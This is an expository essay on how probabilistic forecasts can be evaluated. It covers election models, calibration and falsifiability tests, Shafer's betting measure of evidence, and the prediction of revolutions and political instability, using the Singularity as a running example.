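Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, first compared a forecaster with a pundit who picks the winner by flipping a coin. They assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes, that elections are independent, and that the pundit knows nothing the forecaster knows. These assumptions make each election as informative as possible. They then asked how long it would take for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

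| Share of winners the forecaster calls correctly | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight had called three of the last four elections correctly, which puts it in the 75% row. After one election, a forecaster with that accuracy has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being tied.

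Grimmer and colleagues next compared probabilities instead of picks. If a candidate really has an 89% chance and the same election recurs every four years, a forecaster who says 89% needs 28 years to pull ahead of one who says 50%, and 2,588 years to pull ahead of one who says 85%. They report these figures for both the Brier score and absolute error, but the figures are right only for the Brier score. On absolute error, the 89% forecaster beats the 85% forecaster whenever the favourite wins more than half of the elections, and a forecaster who says 100% beats them both. The favourite has a 97% chance of winning at least two of the first three elections.

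Each presidential election also produces 51 results, one for each state and one for the District of Columbia, which might seem to speed things up. But if the polls miss the same kind of voter everywhere, a forecaster will be wrong in many states at once. With N states, T elections and a correlation of ρ between a forecaster's errors in any two states, the variance of her measured accuracy is:

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

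where σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks only the first term. If ρ is 0.2, then 50 states are worth about 4.6 independent results, and 3,000 counties with the same correlation would be worth only 5.

To see how this works with realistic electoral maps, the three researchers treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to simulate 4,000 years of elections. They then measured how long it would take to establish that the model was better than four rivals.

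| Rival forecast | Years needed, using Brier scores for states | Years needed, using squared error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's own forecast from 2016 | 56 | 116 |
| The Cycle | 68 | 2,116 |
| The Economist | 84 | 1,208 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 88 | 132 |

The real waits would be longer, because voters, parties and polling methods change.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who works on The Economist's forecast, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* that the comparison with a coin ignores most of the evidence. Forecasters predict vote shares as well as winners. If one forecaster predicts 52% of the vote for the Democrat, another predicts 58%, and she gets 52.5%, both have called the winner, but the first missed by half a point and the second by 5.5. Gelman points out that models based on the economy and on which party holds office showed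 clear favourites in 1984, 1988, 1992 and 1996, and the favourites won. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight added that a coin gives the same odds in Wyoming, which votes Republican, as in Connecticut, which votes Democratic. He thought a fairer comparison would be with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time.

Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who began in 1980 and was right 85% of the time could be distinguished from the coin only in 2028, and that a better-informed pundit would be even harder to beat. The comparison with the coin still considers only whether the forecaster picked the winner, so it doesn't address Gelman's point. The comparison with the pundit does, and Gelman agrees with it. A pundit can do as well as a forecast by repeating it. Gelman also agrees that there will never be enough elections to choose between reasonable forecasts by their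 accuracy alone. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) had already listed the difficulty of evaluating calibration among the problems with their own work.

Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, is more optimistic, arguing that several statistical methods can evaluate forecasts in a reasonable time and that forecasts which have survived many elections are probably informative. Survival is weaker evidence when there were many forecasters to begin with, since on average one in 16 people who guess by flipping a coin will call four elections in a row correctly.

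The remaining dispute is therefore whether results can expose bad forecasts, and Gelman is right that they can. A forecaster of the Singularity could follow his advice by giving probabilities for the growth of world output in each of the next ten years, which would yield much more information than one answer in 2100. But growth is correlated from year to year, as results are across states, so ten years would provide less information than ten independent results. Ordinary years would also provide little evidence of how well she judges the chance of an extraordinary one.

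### Can anyone catch a forecaster who exaggerates small risks?

Forecasters who differ only about very unlikely events seem to be the hardest to tell apart. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%.

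Write ε for G's minimum of 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor reason as follows:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε on the logarithmic score and ε² on the Brier score.
3. Over all events, the advantage is therefore of the order of ε² or ε³.
4. The variance of each forecaster's score is about 0.1, so the typical error in an average over N events is √(0.1/N).
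5. That error must be much smaller than F's advantage, so N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε = 0.01, this is a hundred million or a trillion events. They conclude that nobody could detect G's habit from his record.

Narayanan and Kapoor's algebra is right except that it omits the constants. With the constants included, a 95% chance of F being ahead takes about 22/ε⁴ events (2 billion) or 1.9/ε⁶ (2 trillion). But Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast two different sets of events, and nearly all of the variance in step 4 comes from luck on events where the two forecasters have the same policy. F might get more events with a probability near 50%, which are hard for anyone to score well on, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

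If F and G forecast the same events, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and that luck cancels. The calculation for this case is not Narayanan and Kapoor's, and it uses a normal approximation. For an event with true probability p below ε, F's expected advantage on the Brier score is (ε − p)², by the formula that shows the score is proper. Adding this up over all values of p from 0 to ε gives an average advantage per event of ε³/3. The difference between their scores has a variance of about ε⁴/3. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead:

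N ≈ 1.645² × variance / advantage² = 2.7 × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8/ε²

On the logarithmic score, the advantage and the variance are both about ε²/4, so N ≈ 2.7 × 4/ε², or about 11/ε². If every question has a true probability below 1%, they all contribute to the test, and the required numbers of questions fall by another factor of 100.

| | Different events | Same events | Same events, all truly below 1% |
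|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 2 billion | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Brier score | 2 trillion | 80,000 | 800 |

The useful questions are the ones on which F and G disagree, so one can identify them without knowing the true probabilities. On 1,000 of these questions, F's probabilities add up to about 5 events and G's to 10. The normal approximation is rough with so few events, and the real requirement is somewhat higher than the figure in the last column.

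Bigger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose all the events that G puts at 1% have a one in a million chance of happening. Of 300 such events, probably none will happen, and by G's figures there was only a 5% chance of that. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that exaggerating rare risks is undetectable in general.

Part of their argument still holds. A forecaster who answered thirty questions a day would need nine years to reach 100,000. The shorter method requires hundreds of resolved questions about very unlikely events, and it can't settle disputes about tiny probabilities, because telling one in 100,000 from one in a million would take about 300,000 questions instead of 300. The choice of reference class also remains a problem. But about twenty comparable questions would be enough to settle a disagreement over whether events of some kind have a 5% or a 40% chance.

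Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. As they mention in a note, a proper score rewards her for reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is close to the top of her range. But this doesn't exaggerate the risk, because if she is right to be this uncertain on many questions, about 0.5% of the events will happen.

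### Calibration without knowledge

A good record can also mislead people if the forecaster knows how they will judge it. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster predicts rain by a fixed method, Nature can ruin her record by making it rain whenever she gives a chance below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But if she chooses her forecasts partly at random, she can make her probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as she likes, whatever the weather does, even if she knows nothing about it.

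Luciano Pomatto, an economist at Caltech, gives a simple version in his slides *Calibration and Approachability*. Suppose the forecaster says only "25%" or "75%", and we call her calibrated if it rains on at most half of her 25% days and at least half of her 75% days. After 100 days, her record is:

- She said 25% on 50 days, and it rained on 30 of them, which is 5 too many.
- She said 75% on 50 days, and it rained on 15 of them, which is 10 too few.

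For the next day, she chooses each forecast with a probability proportional to the other forecast's error, so she says 25% with probability 10/15 and 75% with probability 5/15. If it rains, a 25% forecast will add to the first error, but a 75% forecast will reduce the second. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With these odds, the increase and the decrease balance on average once she weights each by the size of the error it affects, so neither kind of weather can keep making her record worse. If one forecast's error disappears, she uses that forecast. Her average error shrinks towards zero over time, and a longer list of permitted forecasts gives her finer calibration.

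*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* points out that the method works even when the forecaster is predicting an opponent's moves. The opponent may know the forecaster's probability of drawing each forecast, but must not know which one she will draw.

So calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. This only slightly weakens Alexander's defence of a well-calibrated team's 17%, because he also expected the team to update its numbers in response to news and to agree with other good forecasters. In a contest scored on the same events, a competent meteorologist would get a better Brier score than the ignorant forecaster, because her calibration is good but her refinement is poor. The trick also requires her to learn each day whether it rained, and nobody gets that kind of feedback about the Singularity.

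Other tests have the same weakness. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a general result that Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003. Suppose a test gives its verdict in finite time and will probably pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then an ignorant forecaster can probably pass it too, by choosing her forecasts at random in the right way.

### Paying an expert for a falsifiable theory

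Popper's criterion seems harder to cheat. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) tests it with a contract. Alice wants to hire Bob as an expert but can't tell whether he knows anything. She pays him if he gives her a falsifiable theory and fines him if the theory turns out to be false. She hopes the fine will deter him from accepting if he is ignorant.

In their simplest example, Alice will draw one ball from an urn that may hold balls of ten colours. To be falsifiable, Bob's theory has to rule out at least one colour. Suppose the payment is £15 and the fine is £100. If Bob knows nothing about the urn, he can pick a colour at random and call it impossible. Whatever is in the urn, there is a 10% chance that Alice will draw that colour, so he expects to gain £15 − £10 = £5.

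Alice could cut the payment to £8. An ignorant Bob would then expect to lose £2 and would stay away. So would an honest expert who had looked into the urn and seen equal numbers of all ten colours, because he couldn't name a colour with less than a 10% chance either. Making Bob rule out more colours doesn't help, because Alice then has to pay more to attract that expert.

Olszewski and Sandroni prove that Alice can't do better even if she can go on checking Bob's theory for ever, however large the fine. Suppose she is watching an endless series of coin tosses. Bob picks one sequence of ten heads and tails at random and says that the first ten tosses won't match it. He does the same for the next eleven tosses, the next twelve, and so on. His theory is falsifiable at every point, because some later sequence would always contradict it. But however the coin behaves, the chance that the theory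 ever fails is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + …, or about 0.2%.

A believer in the Singularity could similarly predict that it won't begin on 3 March 2041. The prediction is falsifiable and will almost certainly survive, but it doesn't help us judge whether a Singularity is coming. People who ask for a falsifiable forecast usually want one that rules out something likely, and "no Singularity before 2045" rules out a much more likely outcome than a forecast about a single day.

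Olszewski and Sandroni still find a use for refutation, and they describe another contract that does deter an ignorant Bob. For each theory, Alice picks a date late enough that, according to the theory, the first non-white swan is very unlikely to appear after it. She fines Bob if the first non-white swan does appear after that date. An expert who knows the true probabilities will accept the contract, because he is unlikely to pay. An ignorant Bob can't protect himself by choosing a theory at random, because whatever method he uses, the first non-white swan could appear so late that he would be fined for nearly every theory he might have named. But he refuses the contract only because he judges every contract by its worst possible outcome, and Olszewski and Sandroni admit that the test catches him only if the swans follow that one pattern.

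Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, return to the original contract and let the expert do some research before he commits himself. In one of their examples, there are two possible states of the world, and Bob has to say which one won't occur. Alice pays him 250 but fines him 600 if he is wrong. If Bob is ignorant and guesses, he expects 250 − 300 = −50, so he refuses the contract. If he is an expert, he also starts by giving each state a 50% chance, but he can spend 50 on a study that is right three times out of four. He then expects 250 − 150 − 50 = 50, so he accepts.

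This contract works because Alice no longer has to attract experts who can only guess. But if an ignorant Bob may have opinions that Alice doesn't know, no contract keeps out every ignorant Bob while attracting every expert. The contract also works only if there is a study worth paying for. A historian can visit an archive before she answers a question about the past, but it isn't clear what study could tell an expert whether there will be a Singularity by 2100.

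Another solution, from Pomatto, is to limit the theories that a forecaster may propose. Suppose everyone agrees that a coin has some fixed bias. Bob has to name the bias, so he can't pass just by ruling out one odd sequence. If he says 40% heads and the true figure is 60%, a few hundred tosses will show the error. Pomatto's test compares Bob with an imaginary forecaster who starts with no strong opinion about the bias and learns from the tosses. Bob passes if his theory gave the observed tosses a higher probability than the imaginary forecaster did. Pomatto proves that whenever any test can separate experts from strategic guessers, a test of this kind can too.

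Such a test requires people to agree first on what sort of process they are watching. That is easy for coins but hard for a Singularity, where one person thinks growth follows a curve heading for infinity, another thinks it comes in eras, and a third thinks the past is no guide at all. Pomatto also mentions tests that compare several forecasters, which don't require this agreement.

### How much one event can count

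All these tests need many observations, but a single event can be strong evidence against a forecast. Glenn Shafer explains how in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019). If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, then by her forecast £1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it happens. A critic buys the ticket before anyone knows the outcome. If the event happens, he multiplies his money by 100, and that factor measures the evidence against her forecast. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

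| Forecast of a Singularity by 2100 | Critic's £1 becomes, if he bet on a Singularity and it happens | Critic's £1 becomes, if he bet against a Singularity and none happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £100 | £1.01 |
| 20% | £5 | £1.25 |
| 50% | £2 | £2 |
| 99% | £1.01 | £100 |

Unlike Popper's rule for probability statements, Shafer's method doesn't require a reproducible result, although the critic may have been lucky. The method also explains why Gelman can say that the 2016 election discredited models that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance. A £1 bet on Donald Trump at those odds would have returned £100, compared with only £10 against a forecast of 90%.

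The critic doesn't have to stake everything on one outcome. Suppose his own credence is 40% and the forecaster says 20%. He can bet so that his £1 becomes 0.4/0.2 = £2 if the event happens and 0.6/0.8 = 75p if it doesn't. Shafer shows that every bet of this kind amounts to comparing two probabilities for what happened. The logarithm of the factor by which the critic's money is multiplied equals the difference between his logarithmic score and the forecaster's. If he reinvests his money each time, the factors multiply. After ten such events, of which four happen, he has 2⁴ × 0.75⁶, or about £2.85.

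This makes it possible to test a forecaster who changes the subject every day. Shafer imagines one who forecasts rainfall on Monday and the temperature on Tuesday. A critic bets against the forecasts, starting with $1 and never risking more than that dollar and his winnings. If he has $1,000 after a year or two, he has convincing evidence that the forecasts are bad, even though no two of them were alike.

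The critic has to count his losing bets. Shafer describes a scientist who tests 20 chemicals, each at the 5% level, and gets one positive result. If each test is a $1 bet, she has staked $20 and won $20, so she may have shown nothing. Similarly, if a hundred critics each bet £1 on a different event that forecasters put at 1%, one of them will probably win £100 even if all the forecasts are good. Someone who points to a famous failed forecast after the fact hasn't placed a bet.

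A critic who bets £1 against a believer's 20% forecast of a Singularity by 2100 will have only £1.25 if it doesn't happen. He could do better by betting against her nearer forecasts as she makes them. If she gave each of a series of AI milestones a 20% chance and none of them happened, he would need 21 bets to turn his £1 into more than £100, staking all his money each time.

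## Case studies and statistical models of political revolutions

People who defend putting odds on the Singularity often compare it with a political revolution. Historians have documented well what people expected before past revolutions. Almost everyone who judged a single country did so badly, but researchers who pool data from many countries have done somewhat better.

### What people expected in Iran and Eastern Europe

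Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi fled Iran in January 1979 after a year of growing protests. The economist Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) describes a CIA study from September 1977 that found the Shah's position very secure and his police able to handle the demonstrations that had begun. *The Psychology and Unpredictability of Revolution* (2011), a column written during the uprising in Egypt, reports that five months before the Shah fled, the agency said Iran was not in a revolutionary "or even a 'pre-revolutionary' situation".

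Kuran also notes that the Soviet Union, China, Britain, Turkey and Pakistan supported the Shah almost to the end. This is weaker evidence, because a government may stand by an ally it expects to fall. The best evidence comes from the Shah's opponents. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, said in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in spring 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would admit Khomeini when his French visa ran out in April.

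The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe surprised people in much the same way. *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that in 1983, 7% of West Germans answered "absolutely" or "probably" when asked whether they expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future. In 1989, with reforms under way in Poland and the Soviet Union, 23% did and 44% were unsure. Germany was one country again by October 1990. According to The New York Review of Books, the Soviet leadership didn't discuss Germany when it met on 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall came down. The prime minister said "I smell an overall collapse" while reporting that the Baltic republics were preparing to secede.

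For *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran had a question added to a survey of East Germans in February and March 1990, asking whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

People answering such a question tend to exaggerate how much they foresaw. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. When an outcome had occurred, the students tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. The true share of East Germans who expected the revolution may therefore have been below 5%.

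Kuran deliberately studied only revolutions that nobody anticipated, so these cases don't show that no revolution can be foreseen. He says that other upheavals, such as those that follow long civil wars, come more gradually. To judge the CIA, we would also need to know how often it called a country stable and was right. If an agency calls 100 countries stable and two of them have revolutions within a year, it will look foolish about those two, but a forecast of 2% for each country would have been perfectly calibrated. The CIA's mistake over Iran may have been partly one of wording, since "not even pre-revolutionary" leaves no room for a small chance.

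### Kuran's explanation

Kuran thinks revolutions surprise people because those who hate a government hide their hatred while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. The Czech playwright Václav Havel gave a well-known example in the 1970s of a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the workers of the world and wants to be left alone, but every shopkeeper who sees his sign has one more reason to think people support the regime.

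In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference x, which runs from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's. S is the share of people she expects to side with the opposition in public. She gains from being on a popular side and suffers from betraying her own opinion. In the simplest version, where both effects follow a straight line, supporting the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x) to her and supporting the opposition is worth S + x. She joins the opposition when:

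S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x), which simplifies to S > 1 − x

A woman with x = 0.8 will protest once she expects more than 20% of people to protest. If the police add a penalty worth 0.2 for protesting, she will wait until she expects more than 30%. She ignores what she would gain from a new government, because one more protester hardly affects whether the government changes.

The sociologist Granovetter (1978) called this tipping point a person's threshold, the share of the group they would have to see join a riot before joining too. An instigator has a threshold of 0%, and someone who would never riot has a threshold of 100%.

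A small change in one person's threshold can determine whether a protest spreads. Kuran's *Now out of Never* gives the example of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests alone, which brings the protest to 10%, and it stops there because nobody else will join at that level. But if the second person has a bad day at a government office and her threshold falls from 20 to 10%, she joins and brings the protest to 20%. The third person then joins, which makes 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

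The same bad day can also have almost no effect. The table compares these ten people with another ten whose thresholds are a little higher.

| Thresholds (%) | Protest stops at |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| 0, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 10% |
| 0, **10**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 20% |

Before the bad day, a visitor to either society would see only one protester and could not tell from anything in public view which society was close to an uprising.

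Kuran explains the fall of the Shah in these terms. To avoid seeming to give in to President Carter's campaign for human rights, the Shah relaxed controls on the press and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts. These changes made criticism safer and so lowered thresholds. He also wavered over using force, perhaps because his cancer treatment affected his judgement. Khomeini tried to shape people's expectations. He organised strikes to show how many people opposed the Shah, and told his followers not to attack soldiers, because a soldier's defection would count for more than a civilian's.

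Accidents played a large part in the Russian revolution of February 1917. On 23 February, a rumour of food shortages had sent people in Petrograd out to queue. A large factory complex had locked out its workers, and 20,000 of them were in the streets. Women were leaving work early to march for Women's Day, and hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do. The regiments that normally guarded the capital were at the front, and their replacements were recruits whose units disintegrated when they met the crowd. The monarchy fell within four days. A few weeks earlier, Lenin had told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion.

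### Giving odds on a protest

If nobody can observe thresholds, an analyst cannot be certain whether a protest will spread, but she can still estimate the probability. If she knows every threshold in the first group of ten except the second person's, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is 10 or lower, her credence in a mass protest should also be 30%. That number has the same meaning as any other credence, and she can improve it by learning more about the second person. Someone studying many such societies could also check how often the protests spread. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) did something similar with simulated societies based on Kuran's theory, in which sweeping cascades were possible but rare.

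So the theory limits how confident she can be, but it doesn't imply that revolutions have no probability. Finding out about the second person is hard, though, and secret opinion polls wouldn't be enough. In the 1980s, pollsters interviewed East Europeans who were travelling in the West and found that communist parties would do very badly in free elections. The Czechoslovak government ran its own polls and warned researchers that the results were not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". People with access to such figures knew that the governments were unpopular, but not how many protesters it would take to bring out everyone else, because that depends on fear as well as dislike.

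The sociologist Charles Kurzman, who studied what Iranians were thinking in 1978, doubts that private preferences are stable enough to measure. He explains in *The Psychology and Unpredictability of Revolution* that people who see no chance of toppling a dictator may not bother to form an opinion about it, and then the question can become the most important thing in their lives overnight. Iranians talked politics with butchers and with strangers at bus stops to find out what everyone else was going to do. If Kurzman is right, a perfect poll taken a month before the revolution would still have failed to predict it, because many of the relevant opinions didn't exist yet.

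There is also an argument that crowds are easier to predict than Kuran's example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, dropped the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. If L is the percentage of people already protesting and T is a person's threshold, her chance of protesting is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a large m means that she sticks closely to her threshold. With m = 0.2, a person whose threshold is 20 has a 12% chance of protesting when only 10% have joined. In the first group of ten, two people are in that position, so there is a 22% chance that at least one of them joins the lone protester at the next step. He also has a 12% chance of going home.

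In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations of groups of 100 or more, this extra randomness made the crowd easier to predict. When everyone obeys a threshold exactly, one missing person can stop a protest, and no observer can see the gap. When people sometimes act on impulse, someone usually crosses the gap, and the result depends more on how strongly the group feels overall. The effect was stronger in larger groups. This is encouraging for forecasters, because a country's average opinion is easier to find out than one person's tipping point. But nobody has shown that people in real uprisings behave as randomly as the simulated ones, and Macy and Evtushenko suggest that a chance start of this kind could explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

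Kuran himself forecast that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. He repeated the argument in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, his contribution to a 1995 symposium. In December 2010 a Tunisian vegetable seller set himself on fire after a humiliating encounter with the police, and protests spread across the Arab world. Kuran argued in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate, that the same could happen wherever repression keeps people from saying what they want.

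His forecast has held up well, but it is hard to falsify, because if people did foresee a revolution, he could say it was the gradual kind his theory doesn't cover. The forecast would be easier to test if he listed the countries where he expects surprises and those where he expects any change to be visible in advance.

### Scholars who thought revolutions could be foreseen

Nikki Keddie, a historian of Iran, opened a debate in the early 1990s by asking whether anyone can predict revolutions. She thought historians could explain the Iranian revolution afterwards but that nobody could reasonably have predicted it. The French sociologist François Chazel credits her with helping to launch the idea that events with drastic consequences needn't have equally important causes. He partly accepts the case for unpredictability, because too much remains uncertain about whether people will mobilise.

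The sociologist Jack Goldstone replied to Keddie that we "could (and should)" have foreseen the revolutions of 1989 to 1991. In his theory, a state breaks down when three pressures occur together: it runs short of money, its elites turn against it or each other, and ordinary people become easy to mobilise. In earlier work on the seventeenth century, he had given each pressure a number and multiplied the three, so a state with ample money or loyal elites could survive a lot of popular anger. He argued that all three pressures were visible in the Soviet Union during the 1980s, as growth slowed and educated people lost faith in the system.

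Goldstone may be right that the signs were there, but he wrote the essay in 1993, when he already knew which signs had mattered. Tocqueville likewise explained the French Revolution in hindsight. As Kuran notes, Tocqueville gathered the evidence that it took the world by surprise but also called it inevitable, writing that chance "played no part whatever" in its outbreak. To test Goldstone's theory properly, someone would have to score many countries on the three pressures without knowing which ones broke down.

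Randall Collins has a better claim, because he published his prediction first. In a 1986 book, he used a general theory of geopolitics to predict the decline of what he called the Russian empire. States with more people and resources than their neighbours tend to expand, and so do states with enemies on few sides. Expansion gives them more borders to defend, which raises their costs, and eventually a crisis at the centre lets the outer territories break away. Collins thought the Soviet Union was already overextended and would probably lose Eastern Europe before it came apart itself, which is roughly what happened.

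He was thinking in decades, however, and gave no date. He later argued that a theory of this kind can't be more precise. Suppose someone is certain that a state will break up within fifty years and thinks every year equally likely. Her probability of a break-up is 2% for any particular year and only 22% for the first eleven years combined. Such a forecast can be well supported and still be nearly useless to a diplomat who wants to know whether the state will break up next spring.

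In a 1969 essay, *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that the regime would collapse between 1980 and 1985 after a war with China. There was no war, and the Soviet Union lasted until 1991. His prediction would count as wrong in any forecasting contest, but people remember him as a prophet because he predicted a collapse when most experts didn't.

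His reputation also shows how easy it is to pick out successful forecasters after the event. People had been predicting the end of Soviet rule since 1917, and nobody now quotes those who expected it in 1925. Shafer's critics have the same problem when they don't count their losing bets. Collins can partly answer this objection because he drew his principles from other empires in other centuries rather than inventing them to fit the Soviet case. The obvious next step would be to list every state that was overextended in 1986 by his theory's criteria and check what happened to each.

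In the *American Journal of Sociology*'s 1995 symposium on prediction, Kuran argued that revolutions come as surprises, and Collins defended his forecast. The sociologist Charles Tilly disagreed with how both framed the problem. He thought that there is no general law of revolutions, because each combines common mechanisms, such as a split in the elite or a new alliance, in its own order. On that view, revolutions as a class may have a base rate, but a theory of the whole class will not improve forecasts much beyond that rate.

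Kuran and Collins disagree less than they seem to. Collins predicted that an empire would break up within some decades, while Kuran denied that anyone could have predicted the month. Foran (1997) examined how far the record of past revolutions helps with prediction and, like Collins, looked for conditions that make a country vulnerable. A forecaster could agree with Collins that countries at risk can be identified and still accept Kuran's view that the timing of their fall can't be predicted precisely.

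### The Task Force model

The largest attempt to identify countries at risk of instability came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics whom the CIA began funding in 1994. Goldstone and colleagues published its main result, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, in 2010. They studied countries worldwide from 1955 to 2003 and tried to predict two years ahead which would become unstable.

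"Instability" meant a revolutionary or ethnic war, a genocide, or an adverse regime change, such as the collapse of a state or a sharp move away from democracy. This definition is both wider and narrower than "revolution". It includes Iran in the late 1970s but excludes a peaceful change from dictatorship to democracy, such as Czechoslovakia's in 1989, because that isn't adverse. Kuran, by contrast, counts an event as a revolution if the people living through it think the change is fundamental.

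For each case of instability, Goldstone and colleagues chose three countries at random that were stable in the same year. They then looked for whatever best separated the unstable country from the other three, and needed only four variables:

- The type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy. Partial democracies split into hostile factions were by far the most at risk.
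- Infant mortality, which serves as a rough measure of poverty and bad government.
- Whether four or more neighbouring countries had armed conflicts.
- Whether the government discriminated against a minority.

The model classified over 80% of the cases correctly. This is impressive for four variables, none of which measures private opinions. But a user needs to know how often the model's alarms are right, which depends on the base rate. In the sample, a quarter of the cases were unstable because the researchers chose three stable countries for each unstable one. About 2% of countries actually become unstable in a given year.

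Suppose the model correctly classifies 80% of the unstable cases and 80% of the stable ones. Out of 10,000 country-years (one country-year is one country observed for one year), 200 lead to instability:

| | Becomes unstable | Stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives an alarm | 160 | 1,960 | 2,120 |
| Model gives no alarm | 40 | 7,840 | 7,880 |

Only 160 of the 2,120 alarms are correct, or about 7.5%. In the researchers' sample, 57% of the same model's alarms would be correct. A forecaster who never gave an alarm would classify 98% of country-years correctly, so "80% accuracy" alone is little evidence that a model forecasts well.

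An alarm that means only a 7.5% chance of instability is still useful. That chance is almost four times the base rate and about fifteen times the 0.5% chance for a country with no alarm. A country with an alarm every year for ten years, at 7.5% a year, has a 54% chance of becoming unstable in that time, compared with about 5% for a country with no alarms. An aid agency can use that information, but it won't help an ambassador decide whether to send his family home this month.

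The improvement barely changes the Brier score. A forecaster who gives every country 2% expects a score of 0.0196. One who says 7.5% after an alarm and 0.5% otherwise expects 0.0188, which is only 4% better. When an event is rare, a forecaster can know a good deal about which countries are at risk and still score barely better than someone who knows only the base rate.

The model has also become less accurate. In *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020), Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and colleagues tested it on different periods and found that it did best in 1995 to 2004, the years on which Goldstone and colleagues had checked it, and relatively poorly afterwards. The uprisings in Arab autocracies explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A base rate and a set of warning signs can therefore go out of date within a decade,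 even when they are based on more than a hundred past cases.

### War forecasts, Syria and Nepal

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo now run a more ambitious system called ViEWS. Each month it forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict in each country over the following three years, so its forecasts can be scored constantly. In 2020 ViEWS held a competition in which 15 teams forecast how violence in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. A combination of their models did better than the average team, as averaging often does with human forecasters.

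For a later competition, covering July 2024 to June 2025, ViEWS asked for whole probability distributions. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of 10 deaths in a month and a 10% chance of 5,000. The average is 509, which is far from either outcome and doesn't show the risk of 5,000 deaths, the outcome that matters. The organisers scored each distribution with a measure that works like a Brier score taken at every possible number of deaths and added up. A forecaster of the Singularity could give a distribution for world output in 2050 and have it scored the same way.

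These systems do best where there has been fighting recently, because wars tend to continue. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting the outbreak of violence in a previously peaceful country "the hard problem" of conflict forecasting. They looked for early signs in the topics of more than four million newspaper articles, because there is little other useful data for countries without recent violence. Forecasting the Singularity is an extreme case of this problem, since it has never happened anywhere.

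In December 2024, while the second ViEWS competition was running, rebels overthrew the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad. They began their offensive on 27 November, took Aleppo within days, and entered Damascus on 8 December. Neither statistical model estimated the probability of his overthrow. ViEWS forecasts deaths, and Assad's army collapsed with less fighting than many had feared. The Task Force model forecasts when a stable country will become unstable, and Syria had been at war since 2011.

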